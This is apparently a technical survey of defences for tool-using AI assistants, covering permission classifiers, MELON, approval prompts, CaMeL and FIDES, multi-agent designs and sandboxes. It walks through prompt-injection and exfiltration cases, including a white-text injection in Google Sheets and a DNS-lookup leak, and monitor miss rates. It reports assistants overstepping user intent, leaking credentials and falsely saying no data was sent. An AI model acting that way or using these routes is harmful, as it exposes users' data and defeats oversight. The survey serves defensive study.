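A classifier can judge each tool call before it runs, without a rule written for the task. Anthropic's version, auto mode, began in the coding assistant Claude Code and became the default there for new sessions on several paid plans on August 14, 2026. Anthropic uses the same mechanism in its browser assistant, Claude in Chrome, to check actions such as opening a new website or typing text into a page. Users who prefer to approve actions themselves can switch it off.

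Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and searches, run without a check, as do actions that match the user's own narrow permission rules.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run without a check, because the user can review them through version control.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.

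The classifier is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the version Anthropic describes. It receives the user's messages and the assistant's tool calls, but the software removes the tool results and the assistant's explanations. An attacker's email therefore never reaches the classifier, and the assistant's explanations can't influence its decision. The drawback is that the classifier can't see where a tool call's arguments came from. If the assistant tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the job's name came from a search or the assistant made it up.

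The classifier's instructions are to treat anything the assistant chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" doesn't authorise the assistant to delete branches on a shared server, because the user may have meant only the local ones. More than 20 default rules describe what to block, such as sending internal data outside, mass-deleting cloud storage, turning off logging or searching for login credentials.

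To save time, the classifier first gives a one-word verdict and leans towards blocking. It checks the call again, with written reasoning, only if that verdict is to block. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data.

| Stage | Ordinary calls wrongly blocked | Overeager actions missed | Synthetic data thefts missed |
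|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% figure is a rough estimate because it represents about nine actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. One user had asked Claude to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as consent to overwrite the change's history.

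In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested that weakness with deliberately ambiguous requests. They built 128 scenarios from four routine jobs, such as clearing old branches and restarting a service, and varied how specific the request was, how much damage an error could do and how risky the action was. According to BestHub's summary, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous actions and wrongly blocked 19.8% of the safe ones. The scenarios were much harder than ordinary work, so these rates don't apply to it.

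However, the published counts imply that 51 of the 115 missed actions never reached the classifier because one of the earlier tiers had let them through, so a better classifier would not have caught them.

Sharma and colleagues also tested auto mode and found a leakage of 30.1%, not much better than a rule based on tool names. Auto mode let through 74 of 581 attacks. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since Anthropic designed auto mode to stop actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment, rather than every unnecessary call. The researchers also had to exclude calls that Claude declined to propose. But Permission Assistant, a research classifier that judges each call from the user's request and the call itself, had a leakage of 8.1% while allowing 96.1% of the required calls. Both ran on Claude Sonnet 5, so the model wasn't the limiting factor.

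Some commands match the request exactly and still do harm. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two such commands that auto mode allowed. In one case, the user asked Claude to deploy a project by running a particular program, which also overwrote some of the source code. In the other, a database update also deleted three tables. The classifier couldn't detect the harm from the command because the harmful step was inside the program. The paper proposes running the command in a sandbox first and giving the approver a short report of what changed. For the database update, the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes. Typical approval time stayed at about three seconds, and the cost per task rose from $0.017 to $0.019.

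According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company's classifier now also receives information on whether code is going to a public or private repository and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Anthropic made these changes after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%, including on a set that Anthropic never had access to.

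Anthropic also commissioned a prompt-injection test from Trajectory Labs. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models in auto mode. This is little evidence of the classifier's effect, because the success rate averaged only 0.09% even with all permission checks switched off. An action check had a clearer effect with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where Codex's Auto-review mode cut the rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. Willison (2026) wanted to see more independent confirmation of the Claude result and suggested a malicious software package as one attack to consider.

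Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that researchers have since got harmful commands past automatic approval. Earlier that month, Anthropic had described the classifier as an additional layer of defence that does not eliminate risk, and had advised people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Repeating the step without the user's request

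MELON, the method that Zhu and colleagues propose, needs neither rules nor a trained classifier. An assistant that is doing its job chooses its next call because of the user's request. An assistant under an attacker's influence chooses it because of the injected text, so it would probably make the same call without the request. MELON checks for this at each step:

1. The assistant reads the user's request and the tool results, and proposes its next call as usual.
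2. The same model then reads the tool results with a neutral prompt in place of the user's request. The prompt tells it to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it.
3. The software compares the calls from the two runs and stops the assistant if they are nearly the same.

In the inbox example, the normal run proposes a web request containing the employee's address. The second run, which has the same emails but not the user's request, proposes the same web request, so MELON stops the assistant before it sends the data. If the attacker's message had not influenced the normal run, that run would have written the summary, and MELON would not have interfered even if the second run had followed the message. CheckTool, by contrast, treats any text that by itself triggers a tool call as suspect.

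The two runs may word a call differently, so the software doesn't look for an exact match. It turns each call into a short description and uses an embedding model to convert the description into a list of numbers, with similar meanings producing similar lists. It then calculates their cosine similarity:

```
similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

a, b = the lists of numbers for the two calls
stop the assistant if similarity > 0.8
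```

For emails, the software compares only the recipients. It also keeps every call from the earlier second runs, because a run with no user task may reach the attacker's task sooner than the normal run.

On AgentDojo, MELON cut the average attack success rate from 16.1% to 0.24% with GPT-4o, and from 28.5% to 1.3% with Llama-3.3-70B. But GPT-4o completed 68.0% of ordinary tasks with MELON, compared with 80.4% without a defence. When MELON was combined with a second defence that repeats the user's request to the model, GPT-4o completed 76.3% of them, and attacks succeeded 0.32% of the time.

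MELON wrongly stopped nine of the 97 ordinary tasks (9.28%). In all nine, the user had asked the assistant to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a web page. Zhu and colleagues argue that these are real security risks and shouldn't count as errors. That is reasonable if strangers can edit the page, but a user who wrote the list would see a false alarm.

The researchers also examined 66 attacks that MELON missed across three models. In 48 of them, the attacker aimed to influence the assistant's reply, for instance by persuading the user to buy something expensive, so there was no tool call to compare. In another ten, the second run made a call to fetch information that the normal run already had, so the calls didn't match.

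The second run roughly doubles the number of model calls, and so the cost, though it can happen at the same time as the first and adds little delay. Zhu and colleagues also describe a version with many second runs, each using a different neutral prompt, and average the similarity scores. For this version they give a mathematical limit on the error rate:

```
chance of a wrong verdict ≤ exp( −2n(θ − μ)² )

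n = number of second runs
θ = the average score above which MELON stops the assistant
μ = expected score for harmless (or for malicious) calls
```

With 100 runs, a threshold of 0.5 and an expected score of 0.3 for harmless calls, the limit is exp(−8), or about three in 10,000. The formula assumes that the runs err independently, but they all use the same model and read the same text, so they are likely to fail together. Few developers would pay for 100 extra runs at every step, and the measured results come from the version with a single extra run.

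### Users who intend harm

Checks that judge a tool call against the user's request offer little protection when the user is the attacker. Sharma and colleagues found that auto mode's classifier allowed every call they tried when the instruction to make it was in the user's message. The month before their study appeared, Anthropic described a category of "hard denies", such as sending secrets to an outside service, which the classifier should block even when the user asks. The user can still leave auto mode and run the command.

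The provider can also train the model to refuse harmful requests, or screen requests and tool arguments with a safety classifier such as Llama Guard, which is better suited to detecting harmful content than to finding injections. The user's purpose is often clearest in the request. Arguments can be more ambiguous. For example, a journalist might search for forged passports, although an email ordering one is harmful in itself.

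In *AgentHarm*, Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) measured how often models would carry out such requests. They wrote 110 malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, harassment and cybercrime, and made four versions of each by leaving out details or adding a hint. In one task, the user asks the assistant to find a passport forger and order a passport by email. Each task needs several tools, all simulated, with no effect outside the test.

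A model earns points for completing the steps, so one that agrees to help but does the task badly gets a low harm score. Most of the scoring uses fixed checks, such as whether an email went to the right address. A language model judges only narrow questions, such as whether the email asks for a passport. The researchers also tested a slightly modified version of a jailbreak written for chatbots.

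| Model | Harm score, plain request | Refusals, plain request | Harm score, jailbreak | Refusals, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.4% | 48.9% | 72.7% | 13.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5% | 85.2% | 68.7% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.7% | 78.5% | 56.1% | 3.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 82.2% | 1.1% | 80.5% | 0.0% |

The jailbreak did not make the models less competent. On the harmful tasks it didn't refuse, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9%, almost the same as on harmless versions. Adding an instruction to refuse harmful requests helped some models much more than others. With this instruction, harm scores under the jailbreak fell to 9.5% for GPT-4o and 29.4% for Claude, but Mistral Large 2 still scored 79.5%.

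In some cases, the model refused only after running several tools. Refusing that late can't undo an action such as sending an email, so each call still needs to be checked before it runs. The test covered only models from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't show what current assistants refuse.

### Approval prompts

An approval prompt leaves the decision to the user. In its manual mode, Claude Code asks before it runs a command or changes a file. ChatGPT's prompts depend on the setting for each app. Claude Code's auto mode replaces most prompts, but the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists several actions that still need approval, including those that match a user's "ask" rule, connector tools that an organisation has set to ask, and MCP tools that require the user to take part. Claude Code also goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session,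 and the task waits if nobody is there to respond.

Users approve nearly every permission prompt. Anthropic put the approval rate in Claude Code at 93% when it introduced auto mode and at 97% in August 2026. Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high rate doesn't prove that people weren't reading. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they pay more attention when asked occasionally about a whole task than when asked often about single steps.

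Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous commands in permission prompts by having 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work in a prepared environment. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

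The drop over a session is good evidence of approval fatigue. The 13.6% figure may be too low for ordinary work, because the testers had no code or data of their own to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default.

Its data from real use are consistent with this result but harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, and a language model graded the sessions.

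Frequent prompts also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the assistant not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

### The approval setting in ChatGPT for Google Sheets

Even an attentive user can't reject an action that runs without an approval prompt. In spring 2026, OpenAI released an extension that put ChatGPT in a sidebar in Google Sheets. Users who switched off its "Apply edits automatically" setting expected to approve changes before ChatGPT made them.

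PromptArmor's *ChatGPT for Google Sheets Exfiltrates Workbooks* showed that the setting did not cover scripts. In the security company's demonstration, a user imported a sheet of outside data that contained an injection in white text, and asked ChatGPT to help add the data to a financial model. ChatGPT instead ran the attacker's script with the permissions the user had given the extension. The script copied the financial model, found a link in it to another workbook, and continued until it had taken 12 workbooks. No approval prompt appeared, and the stop button had no effect on a script that was already running.

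The same access let a script edit the workbook or cover the sidebar with an imitation of ChatGPT that recorded what the user typed. The designers had required approval only for edits made to the sheet through the assistant, but a script could reach the same data another way.

PromptArmor reported the flaw to OpenAI on May 8, 2026, received an automated reply, and wrote again on May 12 and 18. It published its findings on May 27. A member of OpenAI's security team then replied publicly that the report had been overlooked in the company's disclosure process. OpenAI removed the model's ability to generate code in Apps Script, Google's scripting language for Sheets, and said it would review similar features in its other products. It did not extend the approval prompt to scripts, so the fix doesn't depend on the user noticing a dangerous one.

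## Keeping untrusted data away from decisions

Filters, training and checks on tool calls all leave some chance that an attack gets through. Another approach is to assume that a malicious message will eventually mislead the model, and to design the software so that the message still can't control what the assistant does. The simplest versions are rules about which tools can be used together. More elaborate versions restructure the assistant so that the planning model either never reads outside text or loses some of its abilities after reading it.

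### Limiting what one assistant can combine

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. Removing any one prevents the theft. Willison prefers this to filtering because he considers a filter that catches 95% of attacks a failure.

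The assistant in the inbox example has all three. The mailbox provides two, because it is private and anyone who knows the address can write to it. The web tool provides the third. A single plugin can also provide all three. GitHub's MCP server, for example, could read public issues, which anyone can file. It could also read private code repositories and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed what it had read. A vendor can close such a leak in its own product, but it can't control what else the user connects.

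Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a similar rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an assistant should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

```
A   can process untrustworthy inputs
B   can access sensitive systems or private data
C   can change state or communicate externally
```

"Change state" covers actions such as deleting a file or making a payment, so the rule applies to more than theft. An assistant that needs all three properties should not act without approval from a person or some other reliable check.

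For the inbox, dropping A means the assistant reads only mail from senders the user trusts. This keeps out most attackers, but not one who has taken over a colleague's account, and the summary would omit every message from a stranger. Dropping B would defeat the purpose, because the assistant must read private mail to summarize it. Dropping C works best here. The assistant can still write the summary, but it loses the web tool and can send mail only to trusted recipients or after the user has checked the draft.

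OpenAI's deep research test is harder because the user wanted the assistant to read the mail and then look things up. Meta allows an assistant to change its combination during a session. For instance, it can browse the web first, then give up outside communication before it opens internal systems. That order doesn't work when the emails determine what to look up, so the user would have to approve the web requests. Meta acknowledges that people may approve such requests blindly, and that an injection can still put false information in the answer.

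### One model plans and another reads

Both rules apply to a whole session, which makes them easy to follow but coarse. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, had earlier proposed a finer division, with two models in one assistant. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never reads outside text. The quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, runs the tools and keeps their results in named variables. The inbox summary would go like this:

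1. The privileged model asks for the messages. The controller fetches them and stores them as `$VAR1`.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller gives the real text to the quarantined model and stores its summary as `$VAR2`.
3. The privileged model tells the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user.

The privileged model receives only the names of the variables. If the restructuring email causes the quarantined model to try to contact the "compliance system", the attempt fails, because that model can't contact anything and its reply goes into a variable.

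The protection fails if the quarantined model's free text reaches the privileged model, since that text may contain the attacker's instructions. Willison allows one exception, for cases where the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed list of categories. The controller can then confirm that the reply is on the list and pass it on. Willison has also described a related pattern in which each sub-agent reads one file and returns only whether the file is relevant, which can still be wrong but can't carry an instruction.

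ChatGPT's web browsing used two models without this restriction. ChatGPT passed web pages to a separate model, SearchGPT, which couldn't access what ChatGPT remembered about the user. The security company Tenable, in its advisory *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, presumes that OpenAI separated the models to reduce the risk of injection through browsing.

Tenable's *HackedGPT*, published in November 2025, reports seven vulnerabilities and attack techniques in ChatGPT. In one of them, according to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Bugs Put Private Data at Risk*, the output of SearchGPT, a separate model, contained an attacker's instructions, which ChatGPT then followed. ChatGPT had memories that could be leaked, while SearchGPT had none. The user would normally have seen the instructions, but SecurityWeek reports that a formatting fault let an attacker hide them. OpenAI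 had fixed only some of the flaws when SecurityBrief UK covered the research.

Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". The design makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model defeats the defence. Even without such a mistake, a manipulated summary could still persuade the user to copy private data onto an attacker's website.

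### CaMeL

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out another gap in the dual-LLM pattern. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and the quarantined model has to find Bob's email address in the meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model will then send the document to the attacker, even though it never read the injected text.

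The researchers propose CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning). As Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, the privileged model writes its whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python before any tool runs. A special interpreter then runs the program and tracks which values came from which others.

Suppose the user asks the assistant to summarise today's emails and send the summary to the HR contact they mention. A simplified program for this could be:

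```
emails  = read_inbox("today")
summary = ask_quarantined("Summarise these emails", emails)
contact = ask_quarantined("Find the HR contact's address",
                          emails, type=EmailAddress)
send_email(to=contact, body=summary)
```

The privileged model wrote these instructions before anyone opened the mail, so a malicious message can't add another tool call. It can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address as the HR contact. To deal with this, the interpreter attaches labels, called capabilities, to every value. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe them as a record of where a value came from and who may read it. In this example, the labels would be:

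| Value | Where it came from | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| `"today"` | The user's request | Anyone |
| `emails` | The mail tool, with text by outsiders | Only the user |
| `summary` | The quarantined model, working from `emails` | Only the user |
| `contact` | The quarantined model, working from `emails` | Only the user |

A message's sender and recipient may both read it, but a colleague and the attacker may not read each other's messages. Only the user may read all the messages that the summary draws on.

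Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that looks at the tool, the arguments and their labels, and then allows or denies the call. The policy for sending mail might be:

```
allow if the recipient is on the user's list of trusted addresses
      or the recipient may read everything in the body
otherwise refuse, or ask the user
```

The attacker's address fails both tests, so the interpreter refuses `send_email`. It would also refuse the real HR address if the user had never listed it, because the labels record where an address came from, not whether it is correct. If the user had asked only for a summary, the program would have stopped after the second line and shown the result, without making any outgoing call.

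CaMeL's main claim is that the assistant can make only the tool calls allowed by a plan based on the user's request and other trusted information. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues call this control-flow integrity in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026). CaMeL's policies also limit the data in each call. Neither protection depends on how persuasive the attacker's message is.

The claim doesn't cover whether the answer is true. For example, the quarantined model might write in its summary that HR needs everyone's password by Friday. The interpreter would show this to the user even though the labels mark the summary as untrusted, because the user asked for a summary of untrusted mail.

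The design also makes ordinary tasks harder. The privileged model has to write code to handle a tool's results before seeing any, so it needs an exact description of what each tool returns. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add such descriptions to both benchmarks they used. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of professional tasks for teams of agents, giving each agent CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Stronger models seem to cope better with planning ahead, although five models are too few to establish a trend.

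The division between the models can also improve privacy. Reading text is easier than planning, so the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own computer. The company that provides the larger, privileged model would then never receive the emails.

### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES lets the model plan one step at a time, as an ordinary assistant does, but restricts what it can do according to what it has read. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. When the assistant combines two pieces of data, x and y, the result gets the stricter label of each kind:

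```
integrity(x and y) = trusted only if both x and y are trusted
readers(x and y)   = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)
```

If Ann, Ben and Cem may read one document, and Ben, Cem and Dora may read another, only Ben and Cem may read a text based on both.

FIDES also labels the conversation as trusted or untrusted. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name, so the conversation remains trusted. The planning model can pass the variable to a tool or have a quarantined model work on it. It can also inspect the variable to read the text, but the conversation is untrusted from then on.

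FIDES checks two basic policies before tool calls. The first allows a consequential action only if untrusted text influenced neither the decision nor the arguments. The second allows data to leave only if every recipient is permitted to read it. Developers can require either policy or both, depending on the tool. In the inbox example, the assistant could open every message and write the summary itself, but the policies would then block a web request to the "compliance system". Meta allows a similar switch in the middle of a session, but FIDES makes it automatically when untrusted text comes in.

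Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated workplaces, and compared it with a basic planner, which puts all tool results directly into the conversation. The attack counts below leave out cases that the researchers judged harmless or wrongly scored on manual review.

| Planner | Workspace tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
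| Basic, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Basic, with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES, no policies | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The policies stopped every attack with either planner. Without them, hiding text in variables was not enough, because the model could still inspect a variable and act on its contents. The variables mainly let the assistant finish more tasks once the policies are on. Costa and colleagues' headline result is that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both use policies. But FIDES completed fewer tasks than the unprotected planner in every environment.

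Part of the loss came from GPT-4o, which often mixed up variable names or read text it didn't need. With OpenAI's reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks under the same policies, up from 41%. With the policies off, it came within 6.3% of the basic planner across all tasks.

The score of zero attacks depends on correct labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. The developer of a real mail plugin has no list of attacks to consult and would have to decide which fields an outsider could write to. If the developer wrongly marks a field as trusted, an injection in it can reach the planning model without changing the conversation's label.

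### Tasks that depend on what the assistant reads

These designs are meant to block some of the lost tasks. Costa and colleagues call a task data-dependent if the right steps depend on what a tool returns. Such tasks make up 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks, but about 43% of its Slack tasks and 44% of its banking tasks. Many of the banking tasks involve reading a file and doing what it requires. Once the assistant has read the file, FIDES blocks the payment, because the labels can't distinguish a genuine bill from one that an attacker has altered.

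Some data-dependent tasks need only a small piece of information. Suppose the user wants the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add the meeting to the calendar. In FIDES, the planning model can have the quarantined model answer yes or no, so that the planning model reads only that answer. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and names into a variable, which goes straight to the calendar tool. A developer can write a policy that accepts a yes or no as safe, since one bit can't contain an instruction. An attacker could still put a false meeting in the calendar.

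CaMeL can handle a choice like this if the privileged model has written both branches into the program. Untrusted text then determines which branch runs, but it can't add a new one. No one can write a usable program for a request such as "do everything on this to-do list" without first reading the list.

The remaining option is to ask the user. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to systems like FIDES. FIDES ran without human help, but the unprotected assistants it was compared with would in practice ask for approval before each consequential action. Kolluri and colleagues therefore counted how many tasks an assistant completes without approval and how many approvals it needs for the rest.

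With o3-mini, a basic assistant that asks before every consequential call completed 24.3% of AgentDojo's tasks without needing an approval, FIDES completed 50.1%, and Prudentia, the system introduced in the same study, completed 59.1%. Prudentia is built on FIDES, but it gives the planning model the policies so that the model can look for a plan that complies with them. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals on average over all the tasks it completed, while FIDES needed 36.8. FIDES completed slightly more tasks (75.7% against 73.2%).

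Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a text. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can confirm once that the email is trustworthy instead of approving ten separate actions. But one mistaken endorsement lets the whole email direct the assistant, including any invisible text. Kolluri and colleagues assume that users stop harmful actions, and they leave the design of the prompts to later work. Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts suggests that this assumption is optimistic, although fewer prompts should help.

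### Agents that give each other work

Developers increasingly split an assistant into several agents, each with its own model and tools, and have a central agent assign them work. Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom helped design CaMeL, tested this kind of system and reported in October 2026 that it does not stay safe even if every agent uses CaMeL.

In their example, the user asked the system to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. One agent read the applicant database and another could send Slack messages and emails. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database. The database agent and the central agent both handled the data correctly, as a value kept out of their planning models' input. But the central agent then put the summary in a request to the messaging agent, which treated the request as coming from its user. The messaging agent's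 planning model read the planted instruction as part of the request and wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because data loses its untrusted label when it passes from one agent to the next. ChatGPT had a similar problem with SearchGPT's answers. The researchers also prove that in any hierarchy of two or more agents with at least one tool that returns untrusted data, some request will lead one agent to include that data in its instructions to another. The proof assumes only that the agents are flexible enough to carry out such a request.

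Their solution, multi-CaMeL, gives each request between agents two parts. The receiving agent's planning model reads the message, while the variables go directly to its program:

```
slack_agent(
    message   = "Send the content to the recipient",
    variables = { recipient: "Julie", content: summary }
)
```

The interpreter refuses any request whose message depends on a tool result. It also keeps the labels on the variables, so the second agent can apply its policies to them.

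To test this, the researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents and made 949 attack attempts for each of five models. Without CaMeL, 12.9% of attacks succeeded on average. When each agent used CaMeL separately, 0.2% succeeded, and all of those had crossed from one agent to another. Multi-CaMeL stopped them all. Its task completion rate on AssetOpsBench was 3.2 percentage points lower than that of separate CaMeL agents, a difference within the margin of error for each model.

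The averages combine very different results for individual models. Without CaMeL, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none succeeded against GPT-5.5. The researchers warn that GPT-5.5's result may reflect the particular attacks in the benchmark, since other tests have found successful attacks on every leading model. They ran CaMeL without any policies on the data in each tool call, so the results apply only to its control over which calls run.

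### Writing the policies and labels

Someone has to decide which addresses are trusted, who may read each file and which actions count as consequential. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that users would have to write and maintain these policies. Willison, who has two decades of experience in application security, says he has trouble thinking through security policies himself and hopes for well-chosen defaults. A language model can write the policies, but those generated in Sharma and colleagues' tests were often too loose.

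CaMeL also checks its policies one call at a time, while the program is running. It may therefore read a hundred emails before it refuses the last step. Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT checks the program before it starts. It converts the program into a diagram of all the states it can pass through, and a model checker, a tool that searches such diagrams exhaustively, looks for a path that breaks a rule. A rule for the HR example could be:

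```
AG( call_send_email → recipient_trusted )

AG = in every state, on every possible path
```

In the program above, the recipient comes from the quarantined model, which CaMeLoT treats as the least trusted source. Before the assistant opened the mailbox, the checker would reject the program and return the path that broke the rule. CaMeLoT turns that path into feedback, which the privileged model uses to revise the program. Rules can also cover the order of steps, such as requiring an administrator's approval before the assistant disconnects a computer from the network.

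CaMeL still has to check facts that become known only when the program runs, such as whether a particular address is on the user's list. CaMeLoT also treats a loop as if it could run any number of times, which can make it reject a safe program. People still have to decide on the rules, although CaMeLoT can use a language model to translate requirements from plain English.

Even under good policies, information can leak through the choice of actions. Suppose a program sends HR a standard message only if the user's mail mentions redundancies. The message contains none of the mail, but anyone who sees it learns that the mail mentions redundancies. Costa and colleagues say that FIDES doesn't prevent this, because preventing it would block too many ordinary tool calls. *The LLMbda Calculus (2026)* describes a related gap in CaMeL's labels, which may not cover what someone learns when a branch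 of the program does not run. One leaked bit is usually tolerable, but a program that runs many such tests could reveal much more.

CaMeL, FIDES and Prudentia all assume that tools are trustworthy, which is a larger omission for plugins. Kolluri and colleagues state that tool poisoning is outside this threat model. The privileged model reads the tool descriptions before it writes its plan, so a malicious description can change the plan, which the interpreter will then carry out. A policy may still block private data from being sent to an unknown recipient, but it can't control what a malicious plugin's own code does on the machine where it runs.

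## Sandboxing the code and servers behind tools

CaMeL and similar designs control which tool calls the assistant makes, but once a call starts a program, that program can do anything the operating system permits. A sandbox restricts those permissions. The same restrictions apply whether the program is malicious, faulty, or legitimate but acting on an injected instruction, so they don't depend on anyone recognising the attack.

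Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it in Claude Code. Most of the prompt was routine setup, but one step sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude carried out this step in 24 of 25 runs. The request came from the user, so there was no injected tool result to detect and no mismatch with the user's instructions. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have prevented this, either by keeping the credential file out of reach or by blocking the outgoing connection. Auto mode's rule against sending secrets outside now also covers this kind of request, but the classifier that enforces it can make mistakes.

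### What a sandbox has to restrict

A sandbox for a tool-using assistant needs limits on five things:

- **Files:** what a program may read, and what it may change.
- **Processes:** which other programs it may start, inspect or stop. Any program it starts needs the same limits.
- **Network:** which outside computers it may contact.
- **Credentials:** which passwords, keys and access tokens it can use.
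- **Running time:** how long it may run before the software stops it.

Credentials need separate attention because they work outside the sandbox. A program that steals a key to the user's cloud account can do damage there without changing any files on the user's machine. A time limit offers less protection, since a theft may take only a second, but it ends a program that is stuck in a loop or waiting for an attacker's next command.

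### Four kinds of sandbox

The main kinds of sandbox differ in how much they share with the host, the computer they run on. The most important shared part is the kernel, the core of the operating system. Programs open files, start other programs and use the network by making requests to the kernel, called system calls. If a sandboxed program can send system calls to the host's kernel, a bug in that kernel may let the program escape.

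| Kind | What it shares with the host | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox, such as Seatbelt on macOS or bubblewrap on Linux | The kernel, the installed software and any files the rules allow | Very little delay, but some programs don't work inside it |
| Container, such as Docker | The kernel and any folders the owner connects | Start-up time and a separate software environment to maintain |
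| User-space kernel, such as gVisor | The hardware and a small part of the host kernel | Start-up time, slower system calls and some incompatible programs |
| Small virtual machine, such as Firecracker | The hardware, through a control program called a hypervisor, and any connected folders | A second operating system to start, and more memory |

A user-space kernel is an ordinary program that handles most system calls itself, so few of them reach the host's kernel. A virtual machine has its own complete kernel. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* rates a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation and the most work to set up. But no kind of separation protects a folder that the owner has connected with write access.

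Anthropic uses three of the four kinds. Code that Claude runs on the claude.ai website goes into a gVisor container on a server, and its files last only for the session. Claude Code uses an operating-system sandbox on the user's machine. Cowork, a desktop assistant for office work, runs code in a full virtual machine. Anthropic chose the virtual machine partly because Cowork's users often can't judge a shell command, whereas most Claude Code users are developers who can.

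### ChatGPT's code environment and the name-lookup leak

When ChatGPT analyses a file, it can write Python code and run it in a Linux container on a server. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reports that OpenAI describes this environment as unable to make direct outbound network requests. Data can leave ChatGPT by other routes, such as a custom GPT's actions, but the user first sees the destination and the data and decides whether to allow the transfer.

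The container blocked ordinary connections, as designed, but it could still look up domain names. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates a website's name into the numeric address a program needs to contact it. A lookup for an unfamiliar name passes from server to server until it reaches one that the name's owner controls. A program can therefore send data to the owner by putting it in the name it looks up, and the owner can send data back in the reply.

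Check Point demonstrated the leak with a custom GPT that acted as a personal doctor. A user uploaded lab results and described symptoms. The GPT gave a normal-looking assessment, while the attacker's server received the assessment and the patient's name. ChatGPT showed no approval prompt, and when the user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, it answered no. The builder of a custom GPT can't normally read users' conversations, so the leak gave a hostile builder access that OpenAI had meant to withhold. A user could also have triggered the leak by pasting a prompt from a website that promised better results.

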